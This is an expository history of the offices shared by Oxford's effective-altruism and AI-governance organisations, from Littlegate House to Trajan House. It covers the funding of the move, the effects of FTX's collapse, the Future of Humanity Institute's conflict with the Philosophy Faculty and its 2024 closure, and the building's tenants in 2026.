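The Forethought Foundation mainly paid students and academics elsewhere to study global priorities, and it supported GPI. Forethought employs its own researchers, who study how the world should handle a possibly rapid transition to AI systems far more capable than people. Since leaving Effective Ventures in 2025, Forethought has had the legal independence that MacAskill and Pomarius planned for the foundation.

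## Shared offices, from Littlegate House to Trajan House

CEA and FHI were neighbours for years before they moved to Trajan House, where CEA still works. FHI began in Littlegate House, an office block on St Ebbe's Street in central Oxford, alongside the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another university research centre. In the early 2010s FHI moved downstairs to larger rooms. Ough describes a central space surrounded by whiteboards, where staff sketched ideas on topics from AI safety to interstellar war.

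CEA was in the same building by the middle of that decade. *The Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford*, FHI's undated profile on the jobs site Idealist, mentions "sharing an office" as part of FHI's close work with CEA. FHI probably wrote the profile between 2014 and 2016, because it describes the Global Priorities Project as current. FHI gave its address as Suite 1, and *Centre for Effective Altruism*, an entry on the fundraising site KindLink, gives CEA's as Suite 2. The entry also lists CEA's annual income as £15,521,709, the exact figure for the year to June 2020, which suggests that CEA stayed in Littlegate House until about then.

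GPI also worked in Littlegate House, and space ran short. FHI reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic, not counting interns and visitors. Sandberg recalls desks "crammed into every conceivable space" and research meetings with standing room only.

### The move to Trajan House

Trajan House is a 1970s office block on Mill Street in Osney, west of the city centre. The University of Oxford leased about half the building for FHI and GPI, and CEA leased the other half, according to *Trajan House*, a notice from the university's estates department. The university expected the two institutes to gain space and collaborate more closely. The Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford's 'effective altruism' dream* wrongly calls the building "university-owned".

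FHI and GPI completed their move to Trajan House in the year to 30 June 2021, according to the accounts of Effective Ventures, then still called the Centre for Effective Altruism. The university had expected them to move "by the end of November" but gave no year, so it almost certainly meant November 2020. Sandberg, however, dates FHI's move to 2021. Either the work overran by a few months, or the institutes took over their rooms on time and Sandberg was thinking of when people began to use them. Most staff were working from home at the time because of the pandemic.

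The move cost more than expected, and donations meant for the two institutes seem to have paid for much of it. The charity held a restricted fund for each institute. The FHI fund had received £2.4 million in the year to June 2020, from donors whom the charity did not name. Over the next year both funds went into deficit:

| Fund | Held in mid-2020 | Spent directly | Moved to general funds | Balance in mid-2021 |
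|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | £2,373,900 | £249,496 | £2,230,484 | −£106,080 |
| GPI | £495,547 | £182,340 | £721,892 | −£408,685 |

The charity blamed the deficits on the cost of the move and refurbishment, and expected a major donor to cover them. It did not itemise the transfers to its general funds, but it spent £1.9 million on improvements to leased property in the same year, so they were probably the institutes' contributions to the building. It transferred a further £146,090 out of the Forethought Foundation's fund. The charity was also due to pay about £331,000 in rent over the following year.

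The interior designer's Houzz page for the project, *Centre for Effective Altruism Oxford University*, describes live and artificial plants in every possible space, including the ceiling, and gives the project's cost as £500,001 to £750,000. The page's title runs the two tenants' names together, which may have added to the confusion about who occupied the building.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $776,271, one to the university and one to CEA, for the office that CEA would share with the Forethought Foundation, FHI and GPI. A committee set the amount by combining its members' separate judgements. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended another £1.5 million to Effective Ventures, which ran the building, for FHI's office space.

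### Working beside CEA

FHI's new rooms were not much bigger than the old ones, and unopened cardboard boxes sat in them for months. FHI no longer had a whiteboard room, and senior researchers came in less often than before. The office had Huel meal-replacement shakes in the fridge and a nap room that university employees, including everyone at FHI, were not allowed to use.

The building also housed the Centre for the Governance of AI and Our World in Data, which publishes research and data on global problems. In 2026 a large cafeteria served lunch every day. *Trajan House* (Benter, 2026), an update by the building's manager, calls the cafeteria an important place for chance conversations between people on different projects.

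In the summer of 2022 much of the talk was about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. MacAskill had recruited him to effective altruism in 2012, and he had worked briefly for CEA in 2017 before starting a trading firm. By 2022 he was a billionaire based in the Bahamas and planned to give large sums to longtermist causes. In Ough's account, every other person at Trajan House, including FHI staff, seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Toby Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

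### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The exchange had used its customers' money to cover trading losses and to pay for sponsorships, political donations and gifts to charity. Effective Ventures had to pay back the roughly $27 million it had received.

The repayment alone did not threaten the charity, whose income in its last full year before the collapse was several times larger. But the Charity Commission opened an inquiry. The Oxford Clarion, in an article very critical of effective altruism, reported the inquiry's findings that the charity had not monitored conflicts of interest involving FTX and that its finances had been a "weak point".

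Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house outside Oxford, in 2022 as a venue for conferences and other events. Its donors reconsidered the project when they had less to give, and the charity closed the venue. Effective Ventures marketed the house at the price it had paid, then wrote down its value by £8.6 million and sold it for £6 million in November 2025.

Money probably played a smaller role in the break-up of Effective Ventures than the Clarion suggested when it concluded that the charity could no longer function without its Silicon Valley donors. Income fell to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025, but several projects had left by then and taken their fundraising with them. The trustees maintained that existing donors still gave enough to run all the charity's activities. The legal risk of keeping many projects in one charity was a reason to separate them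 even if money was plentiful.

### FHI's dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI and its faculty had been irritating each other since well before the move. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and host conferences without going through the university at every step. He thought the faculty was used to filling a post in ancient philosophy and then filling it again forty years later. Sandberg recalls that an administrator jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

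The university had small complaints of its own. Its staff criticised FHI's researchers for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and failed to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. The two sides also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Several former staff said that relations worsened after the faculty got a new chair in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

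The freeze on hiring came in late 2020 and shocked FHI. It could not take on new staff or research scholars, although the faculty later allowed occasional exceptions. There was also a freeze on fundraising. Every former employee who spoke to Ough believed the measures were meant to throttle the institute. The university has not given its reasons, so this remains the staff's interpretation. FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which by the staff's account annoyed the university. The AI governance team left in 2021.

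Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. He wrote a letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. In it, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, writing that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Cotton-Barratt later said he had hoped the letter would help FHI improve. Bostrom thought it was well-meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

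The institute was losing people it could not easily replace. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. By then FHI had shrunk to the number of staff it had when she arrived in 2017. The faculty sent a part-time administrator to cover a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had written in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, said that he believed it, and used a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology, calling it "disgusting" and repudiating it. Some FHI staff thought the apology insensitive.

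The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues. Staff who asked about FHI's future got no answers, because the university would discuss it only with the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

His senior colleagues had meanwhile been looking for a way to save the institute. One idea was for Bostrom to direct the research while a chief executive ran everything else. They also considered joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, but many of them did not want to give up their connection with Oxford. FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of blocking the move to Physics. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

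Hammond heard about the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House and told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. University staff then barred the building's other occupants from using FHI's empty room.

### Explanations for the closure

In its public statement, the university said that it regularly reviews "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided after one such review to close FHI, whose "important contribution" it recognised. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately given a more specific reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. He said he asked whether the email had played any part and was told it had not. But an outside critic quoted in the Clarion called the email "the last straw for the Oxford philosophy department". The university has not contradicted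 Bostrom's account, and the freeze began more than two years before the email came to light.

The Oxford Times quoted Bostrom describing FHI's closure as "death by bureaucracy". He said that pressure to conform had built up because FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy even though most of its researchers were no longer philosophers.

Other former members put more of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" during his time there. Sandberg blames the faculty for a "gradual suffocation", but he also admits that FHI invested too little in university politics, misjudged how its messages would come across and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions are more credible because they come from a loyal colleague of Bostrom's and match what Cotton-Barratt had written three years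 earlier. Poor management helps explain why FHI had so little goodwill when the faculty imposed its restrictions, though it does not explain every restriction.

### Whether moving in with CEA harmed FHI

Ough suggests that moving to what he calls "EA HQ" might not have helped FHI's relations with the university. A former CEA employee told him that the university had "a weird beef" with effective altruism, apparently based on personal grudges.

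The move is unlikely to have caused the dispute. Relations had been getting worse since 2018, and the faculty imposed the freeze in late 2020, around the time of the planned move and before staff were using the new rooms regularly. CEA had already shared FHI's previous building for several years. The university had itself leased half of Trajan House and presented the closer collaboration between its two institutes as an advantage.

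GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI, worked in the same building and had closer ties to effective altruism, yet it outlived FHI by more than a year. This suggests that sharing a building with CEA was not enough to turn the faculty against an institute. Ough attributes GPI's survival to its being "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand.

But GPI employed mainly philosophers and already had a better relationship with the faculty, so the association may have been less risky for it than for FHI. The FTX scandal also damaged the reputation of effective altruists when FHI badly needed allies in the university. The shared address may therefore have made it harder for FHI to recover, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision to close the institute.

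### Trajan House since 2025

CEA took over running the building from Effective Ventures in August 2025, just after GPI closed. Benter names CEA and today's Forethought as the main tenants in April 2026. Others working there came from organisations including Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute, the donor adviser Longview, the grant-maker Macroscopic and the Oxford AI safety group OAISI. Benter mentions no university institute among the current occupants.

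CEA was looking for tenants and had room for three to five more organisations. It offered private offices to groups of three to more than twenty people, desks to independent researchers, and short stays to teams that normally work remotely. It also planned to host visitors, talks and social events in the building in June 2026, after its London conference. The space is probably empty because many of the earlier occupants have left. FHI and GPI closed, and Benter lists Our World in Data and the Centre for the Governance of AI among the former residents.

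CEA wants the building to support both established work and more speculative research, such as what a flourishing world might look like once AI is as capable as people. Benter argues that Oxford is a good place for this because the concept of existential risk, longtermism and the field of AI governance all came out of research there. All three began before anyone moved to Trajan House, and much of the work took place in university institutes that no longer exist. CEA can still give researchers offices, lunch and company, but not the university posts that Hutchinson thought some of the best would insist on.
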